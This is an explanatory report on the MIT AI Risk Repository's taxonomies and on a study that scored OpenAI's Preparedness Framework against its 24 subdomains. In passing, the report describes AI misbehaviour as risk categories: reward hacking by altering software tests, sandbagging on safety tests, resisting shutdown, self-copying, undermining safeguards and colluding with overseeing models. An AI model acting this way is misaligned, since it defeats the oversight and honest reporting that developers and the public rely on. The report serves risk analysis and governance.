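# The MIT AI Risk Repository as a yardstick for frontier developers' risk coverage

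## What is the MIT AI Risk Repository, and why compare company safety frameworks with it?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free public database of ways artificial intelligence (AI) might cause harm. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere copied its 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and sorted them into a common scheme. The risks include chatbots that leak personal data, AI-assisted fraud, job losses, the electricity that data centres consume, help with building weapons, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

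Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, work from much shorter lists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others have each published a policy on how they identify, test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Companies use different names for these policies, but the general term is frontier safety framework. Most frameworks name between two and five kinds of risk. Researchers compare a company's framework with the repository's list to see which known risks the framework covers and which it leaves out.

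### Who built the repository and what is in it

Ten researchers wrote the paper behind the repository, *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024). Four worked at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing, and two at the University of Queensland in Australia. The others came from MIT's computer science laboratory, KU Leuven in Belgium, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety) and Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems for risks. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for the work and, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a team at MIT FutureTech, now maintains the repository with colleagues in Queensland.

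The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the repository's three parts. The AI Risk Database is a spreadsheet that links each risk to its source document, with a quotation and page number. The Causal Taxonomy classifies the risks by who or what causes them, whether they are caused intentionally, and whether they occur before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy classifies them by hazard or harm, in 7 domains and 24 numbered subdomains, such as 6.6 Environmental harm. Comparisons with company frameworks use the 24 subdomains.

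Slattery and colleagues followed the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI. This definition sets no minimum severity, so it covers both a chatbot that swears at its users and one that helps somebody start a pandemic. Frontier safety frameworks start from severe harm, and much of the later argument about whether the comparison is fair stems from this difference.

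### How the team found the risks

The team gathered risks from existing literature through a systematic review, a search under rules that researchers set and publish beforehand. On 4 April 2024, they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for English-language work that combined terms for AI with terms such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and terms such as "risk" or "harm". The search and its follow-ups brought in more than 17,000 records, according to CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory.

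Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. The search nearly left out one of four key papers they already knew, which the program had placed several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different learning model, the paper appeared within the first two records. They then checked the reference lists of the included documents, looked up later work that cited those documents, and asked the authors and other experts what was missing.

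The repository includes only documents that propose their own classification of AI risks, and that classification must apply across places and industries. The team left out lists for a single sector, such as medicine, and papers about a single type of harm. The repository therefore reflects the risks named in general lists, and a hazard that only radiologists discuss could well be absent.

Five authors then copied out the risks, staying as close as they could to the original wording. They built the two taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis, which involves sorting the risks with an existing classification, changing the categories where risks do not fit, and repeating until they do. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would have reduced the chance of error, and that they have not tested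 whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. The same uncertainty applies to mapping a company document onto the subdomains.

### From 43 documents to 74

The first version, released in August 2024, drew about 770 risks from 43 documents and had 23 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *December 2025 Update* (2025), 13 documents were added in December 2024, 9 in April 2025 and 9 in December 2025. The April 2025 version had 1,612 risks from 65 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the current account, appeared in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 and reports 24 subdomains and 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

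The team added subdomain 7.6, Multi-agent risks, along the way. It covers harms from interactions between AI systems, such as collusion or a failure in one system that sets off failures in others. Only 7% of the 74 documents mention it.

The number of risks more than doubled while the list of subdomains grew by one, which suggests that the list is fairly complete, at least for this kind of literature. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the method favours fitting a new risk into an old category over making a new one. Scores "out of 23" and "out of 24" come from different versions, and some of the Initiative's own pages still show the older totals, so a comparison needs to state which version it used.

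### What a frontier safety framework is

The term *frontier safety framework* is newer and narrower than *AI risk taxonomy*. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, defines them as company policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Companies differ on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

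METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In October, the British government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the international AI safety summit it was about to host at Bletchley Park, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

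A few companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out the terms. Each company that had not yet published a framework would publish one explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models. The framework would define when a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, and describe what the company will do to stay below that threshold. If no mitigation is enough, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The announcement does not list the risks a framework must cover, and its only example is misuse by bad actors.

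Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

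A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a risk, describes the capability at which a model would make that risk serious, tests its models for that capability, and commits to particular safeguards if a model has it. One example is OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

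METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. All twelve contain safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions under which the company would halt development. The threats the frameworks cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A few also cover other risks, including harmful manipulation in Google DeepMind's framework and unlawful discrimination in Cohere's and NVIDIA's.

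These documents are no longer purely voluntary, and they change quickly. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, but that some still lacked quantitative thresholds or genuinely independent audits. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. A finding about what Anthropic's framework omits may therefore be out of date within months.

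### Why use an outside list

The Seoul commitments left each company largely free to choose which risks its own framework covers. Someone who reads only the framework can judge whether its thresholds are precise and its promises firm, but will find it much harder to tell which risks the company considered and dropped, or never considered. For example, in METR's comparison, Meta's and G42's frameworks each contained all nine common elements, yet Meta named only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and G42 named only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

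Comparing the companies only with one another cannot reveal a risk that all of them leave out. When the repository launched in 2024, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, called it a "comprehensive checklist". The team planned to use it to find shortcomings in how organisations respond to risks, for instance where everybody attends to one risk and overlooks others of similar importance.

The argument for using the repository rather than another outside list is that individual lists have large gaps. On average, the repository's 74 source documents mention 8 of its 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentions 20. A comparison based on one of those lists would miss any risks it omits. The repository is broader, but it contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether an unaddressed subdomain is a grave omission or a trivial one.

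Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the 24 subdomains as a checklist during design reviews, before deployment, and use the taxonomies to structure safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They propose that auditors organise their audits around the seven domains and draw on the individual risks in the database when deciding what to test. A company could then demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses "each relevant subdomain", which leaves room for judgement about which subdomains are relevant. The proposal also concerns a company's risk management as a whole, which may be spread over many documents, so holding one published framework to all 24 subdomains is a stricter test than the one they propose.

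The MIT team has begun to apply the list to companies in general. *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson's slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a search through some 13,000 public documents from more than 150 companies, including annual reports, web pages and responsible-AI policies, to see which of the 24 subdomains each company responds to. The results were still preliminary, and Thompson listed extending the work to frontier developers among the gaps the team would like help filling.

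## How do the repository's two taxonomies classify a risk?

Each risk in the repository has labels from both the Causal Taxonomy and the Domain Taxonomy. If a chatbot invents a drug dose and a patient takes it, the causal labels are AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and the subdomain is 3.1 False or misleading information.

Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies because the published lists came in two types that were hard to merge. Some lists sort risks by cause, for example by whether somebody made a system dangerous on purpose, while others sort them by the harm that results, such as lost privacy or lost jobs. When they looked for a single scheme, they found that specific harms often didn't fit the causal categories, which were also too broad to be much use on their own.

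### Building on older taxonomies

Both taxonomies come from best-fit framework synthesis, a method developed for reviews of health studies. Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, used it to review 20 papers on how adults feel about taking substances that might prevent bowel cancer. They took 14 themes from an existing model, sorted the evidence under them, and added new themes for evidence that didn't fit. "Best fit" means the starting model only has to be close enough to be useful.

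Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, set out the steps more fully in a review of employees' views on workplace programmes for giving up smoking:

1. Search systematically for published models or theories on the subject.
2. Reduce the chosen model to a list of themes and define each one.
3. Sort the evidence from the included studies under those themes.
4. Look for patterns in the evidence that fits nowhere, and add themes for it.
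5. Return to the evidence to work out how the themes relate to one another.

The method is quick because researchers can usually put much of the evidence straight into existing themes and need slow, interpretive work only for the rest. In *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, Dixon-Woods (2011) thought it might especially suit urgent policy questions, where people can accept a less developed answer. The drawback is that the starting model influences what researchers see. Slattery and colleagues call this model a "lens", and they tried to limit its effect by coding the exact wording of each source.

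The choice of starting model therefore matters. In the smoking review, Carroll and colleagues found five suitable papers that drew on three theories. They saw no good reason to prefer one, so they merged them all. The MIT team instead started each of its two taxonomies from a single existing one, chosen partly because other researchers had cited it often.

For its causal taxonomy, the team started from Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classifies the ways an AI system might become dangerous. It defines eight pathways by combining two timings (before or after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently). For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under pathway B, which covers danger caused on purpose after deployment.

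The coders soon had trouble with the term "cause" because it seemed to include intent and timing. They replaced it with "actor", then changed that to "entity" after a reviewer objected that a tool, such as a gun, is not an actor. They also reduced each question to three answers, because almost every clearly described risk fit one of two, and the third could cover the rest.

To classify harms, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which lists 20 risks in six areas. One researcher tried to code 100 risks with it. Many of the risks that didn't fit concerned safety failures, attacks on AI systems, competition between developers or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains, and the researcher coded another 100 risks, then the remaining 577 after more changes. The team then split one subdomain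 in two, which brought the total to the 23 categories of the first public version.

The first list, from Weidinger and colleagues, had no category for competition between developers, governance failure, AI systems with goals of their own, or dangerous capabilities. The closest it came to weapons was help with writing code for cyberattacks. The team relied most on its own judgement when it added these subjects to the last list. They are the subjects most relevant to frontier safety frameworks, so the part of the repository that matters most for comparing companies takes the least structure from the first list. The team wrote its short definitions of the subdomains only after this first full round of coding. Carroll and colleagues had defined their themes before coding, because they had learned from their earlier review that two people can read the same label differently.

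### The Causal Taxonomy

The Causal Taxonomy consists of three questions, and each risk gets exactly one answer to each. The shares below come from Slattery and colleagues.

| Question | Answer | Meaning | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: who or what causes the risk? | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Human | A person's decision or action causes it | 38% |
| | Other | People and AI cause it together, or the cause is unclear | 20% |
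| Intent: does somebody or something mean it to happen? | Intentional | It is an expected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected result of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Pre-deployment | It occurs before the system is in use | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and release | 62% |
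| | Other | It occurs in both periods, or the source gives no time | 25% |

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in this way. Many of the others were too vague or not really risks. One source, for example, had an entry called "Governance - Regulation" but did not explain how regulation was a risk.

"Other" applies when the source is unclear or when two answers clearly apply. For example, one source lists the risk that an AI system may violate people's privacy by gathering data, handling it or drawing inferences from it. This could be deliberate or accidental, so its intent is "Other".

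The most common combination, at 18% of risks, is a human who causes harm intentionally after deployment, such as a scammer or propagandist. The second most common, at 14%, is an AI system that causes harm unintentionally after deployment, such as a hiring program that turns down qualified women. An AI system that causes harm intentionally after deployment accounts for only 5%.

These figures describe what people have written about AI, not rates of actual harm, because the coders recorded each risk as its source presented it. The figures for real events can differ greatly. An automatic classifier has applied the same three questions to 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. It labelled AI as the cause in 71% of them and humans in 28%, and placed about 97% after deployment and 2% before. Part of the difference arises because an incident has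 to happen and be noticed before it can be recorded, which is much more likely once a product is on sale. The automatic labels may also contain errors.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the split to design policy, with training requirements for risks caused by humans and technical standards for those caused by AI. The coding seems too dependent on wording for this use. "Criminals use chatbots to write malware" counts as a risk caused by humans and "chatbots can write malware" as one caused by AI, but a regulator would want the same safeguards for both.

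Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the MIT team took it to mean use by end users and not only by developers. On that reading, if a frontier developer's own engineers have used a model for months but no customer has, the model is still pre-deployment, and harm from it belongs to the 13% of risks classified that way.

### The Domain Taxonomy

In the Domain Taxonomy, the first digit of each subdomain's number shows its domain: 1 is discrimination and toxicity, 2 is privacy and security, 3 is misinformation, 4 is malicious actors and misuse, 5 is human-computer interaction, 6 is socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 7 is AI system safety, failures and limitations. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 risks under these headings.

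The last column below combines the two taxonomies. For each subdomain, it shows the entity that the source documents most often present as the cause, and the share of the subdomain's risks attributed to it.

| Subdomain | Plain definition | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | AI treats or portrays people unfairly because of race, gender or another sensitive trait | AI (71%) |
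| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | AI shows users hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise harmful material | AI (84%) |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | AI works less well for some groups, such as speakers of less common languages | AI (59%) |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | AI leaks private information or correctly infers it | AI (60%) |
| 2.2 AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI systems or in the software and hardware they run on | Human (78%) |
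| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI gives people wrong information by accident | AI (87%) |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalised AI content leaves people without a shared picture of the world | Other (41%) |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People use AI for mass propaganda, censorship or spying | Human (72%) |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People use AI to attack computer systems, make or use weapons, or harm many people | Human (76%) |
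| 4.3 Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation | People use AI to cheat, defraud, blackmail or humiliate others | Human (81%) |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users trust AI too much or come to depend on it | Human (45%) |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand over important decisions to AI and lose control of their lives | Other (50%) |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Those who own or control powerful AI gain too much power and wealth | Human (69%) |
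| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | AI removes jobs or makes them worse, and widens inequality | Human (46%) |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI output lowers the value of people's creative and skilled work | Human (48%) |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems | Human (65%) |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Rules and oversight fail to keep up with AI | Human (55%) |
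| 6.6 Environmental harm | Building and running AI consumes energy and materials and causes pollution | AI (46%) |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI acts against what its designers or users want, or against ethical standards | AI (74%) |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI has abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as deception or weapons design | AI (90%) |
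| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | AI makes errors or breaks down in unfamiliar conditions | AI (66%) |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | People cannot tell how an AI system reaches its decisions | AI (51%) |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | People mistreat AI systems that may be able to feel | Human (67%) |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI systems that interact fight, collude or set off failures in one another | AI (66%) |

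The figure for 7.5 means little, because only two documents discuss the subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website numbers fraud 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons 4.3, but the published paper has them the other way round, as above, and so do the comparisons with company frameworks that cite it.

The 24 subdomains include harms, such as environmental harm; situations that make harm more likely, such as competitive dynamics; and dangerous capabilities, which may never hurt anybody. One disaster could therefore involve several subdomains in turn. For example, two companies might race to release a model (6.4) that regulators have no power to inspect (6.5). If the model can design pathogens (7.2), a terrorist might use it to make one (4.2). Anyone sorting a company's safety framework into these categories has to decide which stage of such a sequence each passage is about.

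### Five subdomains that decide many scores

For most subdomains, such as the one that includes carbon emissions, it is clear whether a frontier safety framework covers the risk. The difficult cases are mostly in subdomains 4.2, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1 and 7.2, because frontier frameworks deal mainly with weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control.

The most detailed published attempt to apply the subdomains to a framework, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), shows the problem. Saeri is one of the repository's creators. The paper compared the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework with all 24 subdomains and found that the framework called for some evaluation or research in only six, including these five.

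**4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm** includes malware, attacks on power grids, high explosives, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drones that choose their own targets. In an early draft, lethal autonomous weapons had their own subdomain under system safety. Slattery and colleagues now treat them mostly as misuse because people usually deliberately choose to use them, though they accept that such a weapon could also malfunction or escape control. A company that tests its models only for help with biological weapons has addressed a small part of 4.2, and a yes-or-no score would hide this.

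**6.4 Competitive dynamics** covers how companies and governments behave, so testing a model can't measure it. Developers may skip safety work to release a product first, and armies may let AI control drone swarms because they fear that a rival will. Coggins and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework some credit for a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability. The clause applies only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI says so publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival. The clause addresses competition, but Coggins and colleagues think it makes OpenAI more willing to deploy dangerous systems.

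The repository paper's long description of **6.5 Governance failure** is mainly about public rules. It covers courts that cannot decide who is liable, laws that come years too late, and regulators who know far less about a model than the company that built it. But the short definition also mentions "oversight mechanisms", which could include a company's own. OpenAI's framework describes AI self-improvement as a risk partly because new capabilities might appear too fast for the company's "current oversight practices". Coggins and colleagues counted OpenAI's tests for self-improvement under 6.5 for that reason, but a reader who thinks 6.5 covers only public rules would give OpenAI no credit for them there.

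**7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values** covers what researchers usually call misalignment. The system might resist being shut down, gather money or computing power because these help with almost any goal, or behave well only while it believes someone is watching. **7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities** was part of the same subdomain until the last revision. The team separated them because the old category mixed how a system behaves with what it can do. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another server belongs under 7.2, and a test of whether it tries to do so without being asked belongs under 7.1.

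The definition of 7.2 lists deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether somebody is testing it) and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). The long description draws heavily on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper led by a Google DeepMind researcher about testing models for such abilities. Frontier safety frameworks draw on the same idea of what to test for, so their contents resemble 7.2.

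### Three risks, classified

A data centre's emissions clearly belong in subdomain 6.6, but the causal labels are harder to assign. The repository's coders recorded AI as the cause of 46% of environmental risks and humans as the cause of only 29%, although "human" seems the natural entity here because people decide to build the data centre and choose its power supply. The coders presumably chose AI more often because many sources contain sentences like "large models consume vast amounts of electricity", in which the model is the subject.

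The best label for intent is "unintentional", which the coders chose for 67% of these risks, but it fits awkwardly. The definition requires an unexpected result, and anyone who signs a contract for a gas-fired power station knows it will emit carbon dioxide. The taxonomy has no category for a side effect that people foresee and accept. The label for timing is "Other", because both training and everyday use consume power. The repository paper illustrates this label with the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need.

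Developers often train a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. If they reward it for passing software tests, it may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the software, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The definition of subdomain 7.1 explicitly includes reward hacking, so the risk belongs there, although someone classifying the risk might choose 7.3 if the source described the same episode as a plain design error.

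The entity is AI if the source focuses on what the model does, and human if it attributes the risk to developers choosing a bad reward. Coders marked 74% of risks in 7.1 as AI. The timing is pre-deployment, since no customer has used the model yet, but it changes to "Other" if the behavior persists after release. Intent is the hardest to classify because the definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. The developers did not expect the result, which suggests "unintentional", but changing the tests is how the model gets its reward, which suggests "intentional". Coders marked 52% of risks in 7.1 as intentional and only 14% as unintentional, so they seem usually to have judged intent by the AI system's goal.

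If a novice uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, the causal labels are clearly human, intentional and post-deployment. The subdomain is 4.2 because somebody uses AI to make a weapon. This combination of causal labels is the most common in the database and is typical of 4.2, where 76% of risks have a human cause, 85% are intentional and 89% occur after deployment.

The same danger can also be described as a capability of the model, as in "the chatbot can guide a novice through making a pathogen." The risk then fits 7.2, whose definition includes weapons development. The causal labels probably change too, since 90% of the risks in 7.2 have AI as the cause, and coders marked as many of them "Other" for timing as "post-deployment." OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons has this form because it depends on whether a model can give a novice meaningful help, but the harm it is meant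 to prevent belongs to 4.2.

### How one risk can fit two subdomains and have only one label

The team has since tried to separate 4.2 (weapons) from 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) more clearly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk, and gave a test for telling these two apart. A harm belongs in 4.2 if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in 7.2 if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. By this test the novice's attack is 4.2, while a model's general ability to design pathogens is 7.2. Saeri and colleagues admit that the two overlap in practice, and think an AI system that helps somebody synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

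The repository's domains overlap, but its coders put each risk into only the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues write that the domains are "not mutually exclusive" and that some risks span several of them. Their methods section and Saeri and colleagues both describe the single-domain rule. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could go under misinformation or under malicious actors, and the coder picks whichever fits best.

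The Causal Taxonomy handles such cases differently. If a risk fits both "human" and "AI", the coder marks it "Other", so readers can see how often the choice was unclear. The Domain Taxonomy has no "Other", so a close call for 4.2 looks the same in the results as a risk that fits only 4.2. The percentages for each subdomain may therefore understate how much of the literature bears on a category like 7.2 that overlaps with others.

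The single-label rule applies to the database, but researchers don't have to follow it when sorting the contents of a company's framework, and Coggins and colleagues did not follow it consistently. They credited OpenAI's tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities to 4.2 alone, although the definition of 7.2 includes weapons development and hacking. They credited its tests for AI self-improvement to both 6.5 and 7.2. Each decision is defensible, but a different choice about double counting would change how much of the list OpenAI appears to cover.

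## What did researchers find when they mapped OpenAI's framework onto the 24 subdomains?

Coggins and colleagues posted their study of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on 29 September 2025 and revised it two weeks later. They examined which risks OpenAI prioritizes testing for and how firmly the framework commits the company to reducing them. They concluded that OpenAI plans some testing in three of the 24 subdomains and some research in three more, but that the framework guarantees none of this work.

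The researchers studied the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a 21-page document from April 2025 that followed a "Beta" published in December 2023. It covers only "severe harm", which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A list of risks and a scale of verbs

To find out which risks OpenAI covers, the team matched the risks that OpenAI singles out for evaluation with the 24 subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy. They chose the repository because it was recent, thorough and seemed credible to researchers, pointing to its 97 citations on Google Scholar.

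To judge how firm the commitments are, they used affordance theory, which began in psychology and deals with what an object makes possible for a particular person. In their example, a football makes a game possible, but only if somebody finds it, can play, and lives among others who want to play. Jenny Davis, a sociologist and one of the study's authors, had earlier developed a set of verbs for how strongly an object pushes people towards an action. Four of them matter most here, from weakest to strongest:

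- **Allows:** the document leaves people free to do something but doesn't push them towards it.
- **Encourages:** it makes the action easier or more attractive.
- **Requests:** it calls for the action, but people can ignore the call.
- **Demands:** people can't get around it.

An online form "requests" a phone number if the box is optional and "demands" it if the form won't submit without one. "Discourages" and "refuses" describe resistance to an action, and "refuses" is as absolute as "demands".

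### Where OpenAI's categories fall

OpenAI tests its models for three kinds of capability, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

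For AI self-improvement, High means that, compared with 2024, a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a jump between model generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

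Coggins and colleagues placed two of OpenAI's three categories (biological and chemical risk, and cybersecurity) in subdomain 4.2, and the third, AI self-improvement, in both 7.2 and 6.5. The three categories therefore fall into three subdomains, but the equal numbers are a coincidence.

OpenAI also has five Research Categories, which it studies but doesn't yet test for systematically. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The other four concern models that might escape control: acting alone over long periods, copying themselves and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in safety tests than in real use.

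| Verdict | Subdomain | What the verdict rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | None | |
| Requests some evaluation | 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | Tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities |
| | 6.5 Governance failure | Tests for AI self-improvement |
| | 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Tests for AI self-improvement |
| Requests some research | 6.4 Competitive dynamics | A clause on adjusting safeguards to those of rivals |
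| | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Research into models that might go "rogue" |
| | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | The study gives no reason |
| Allows evaluation | All of domains 1, 2, 3 and 5; also 4.1 and 4.3, 6.1 to 6.3, 6.6, and 7.4 to 7.6 | OpenAI may test for these risks but makes no commitment to do so in the framework |

The four domains that fall entirely in the bottom row are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction.

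### Partial coverage within 4.2

Partial coverage matters most in subdomain 4.2, where OpenAI committed to testing for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities but only to researching nuclear and radiological ones. Coggins and colleagues found no commitment to test for or research autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, which also belong to the subdomain.

Even chemical threats get less coverage than the category's name suggests. In a footnote, OpenAI says it will prioritize biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and will use the results to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for the whole category. OpenAI might therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but poor at biology, a possibility Coggins and colleagues don't mention.

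OpenAI says it doesn't test its models' nuclear capabilities because the relevant knowledge is classified and can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. It adds that building a bomb also requires fissile material and special equipment. OpenAI does test whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. So "research only" is accurate about OpenAI's measurement of nuclear capabilities but leaves out its testing of this safeguard.

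### Deployment and the chief executive

The rest of the study covers what happens after a test. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision on releasing a model. The chief executive also appoints the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

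Coggins and colleagues doubt that the committee is independent because, they say, chief executive Sam Altman co-leads it. They cite OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee, but Altman left the committee that September.

They also argue that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with a "Medium" capability for severe harm. OpenAI had released o1 after rating it Medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. The 2025 version of the framework dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational role. "Allows" seems more accurate than "encourages", since removing a label doesn't make releasing a model any more attractive.

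### How reliable are the placements?

Coggins and colleagues describe how they identified OpenAI's priorities and mapped them onto the subdomains, but they report no independent check of their coding, such as a second person coding separately or an agreement score. Their endnotes explain four of the six positive verdicts, but not those for subdomains 7.1 and 7.3.

The verdict on 7.3 is the hardest to reconstruct because none of OpenAI's five Research Categories is about AI systems that make errors or break down. Sandbagging comes closest, but a sandbagging model has the ability and is hiding it.

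The verdict on 6.4 is also debatable. OpenAI doesn't list competition as a Research Category. The clause on rivals applies only if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a dangerous system. Coggins and colleagues presumably counted this confirmation as research, so one of the six positive verdicts is based on a passage that they believe increases risk.

Other verdicts look too low. Coggins and colleagues gave only "allows" to subdomain 2.2, which covers attacks on AI systems and the computers they run on. Yet the framework contains about two pages of security practices that OpenAI says it will require for High-capability models, including simulated attacks and independent audits. The team was looking for risks that OpenAI had chosen to evaluate, so a risk that OpenAI mainly guards against could get no credit. The verdict on subdomain 7.6 also looks too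 low, because the subdomain includes collusion between AI systems, and OpenAI's research on undermining safeguards covers models that collude with the models overseeing them.

The verdict on 7.1 may also be too low. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI widely uses a model with High cyber capability inside the company, a requirement that goes beyond research. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, welcomed the prominence given to misalignment during internal use. Clear coverage doesn't guarantee adequate treatment, however, and the same commentary called the framework "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment risks, because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

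A strict reader might therefore accept only three of the six positive verdicts (4.2, 7.1 and 7.2), while a generous reader might add 2.2 and 7.6 to make eight. Either way, most of the 24 subdomains stay in the bottom row. On any reasonable reading, the framework includes no plan to test for job losses, unfair treatment or carbon emissions.

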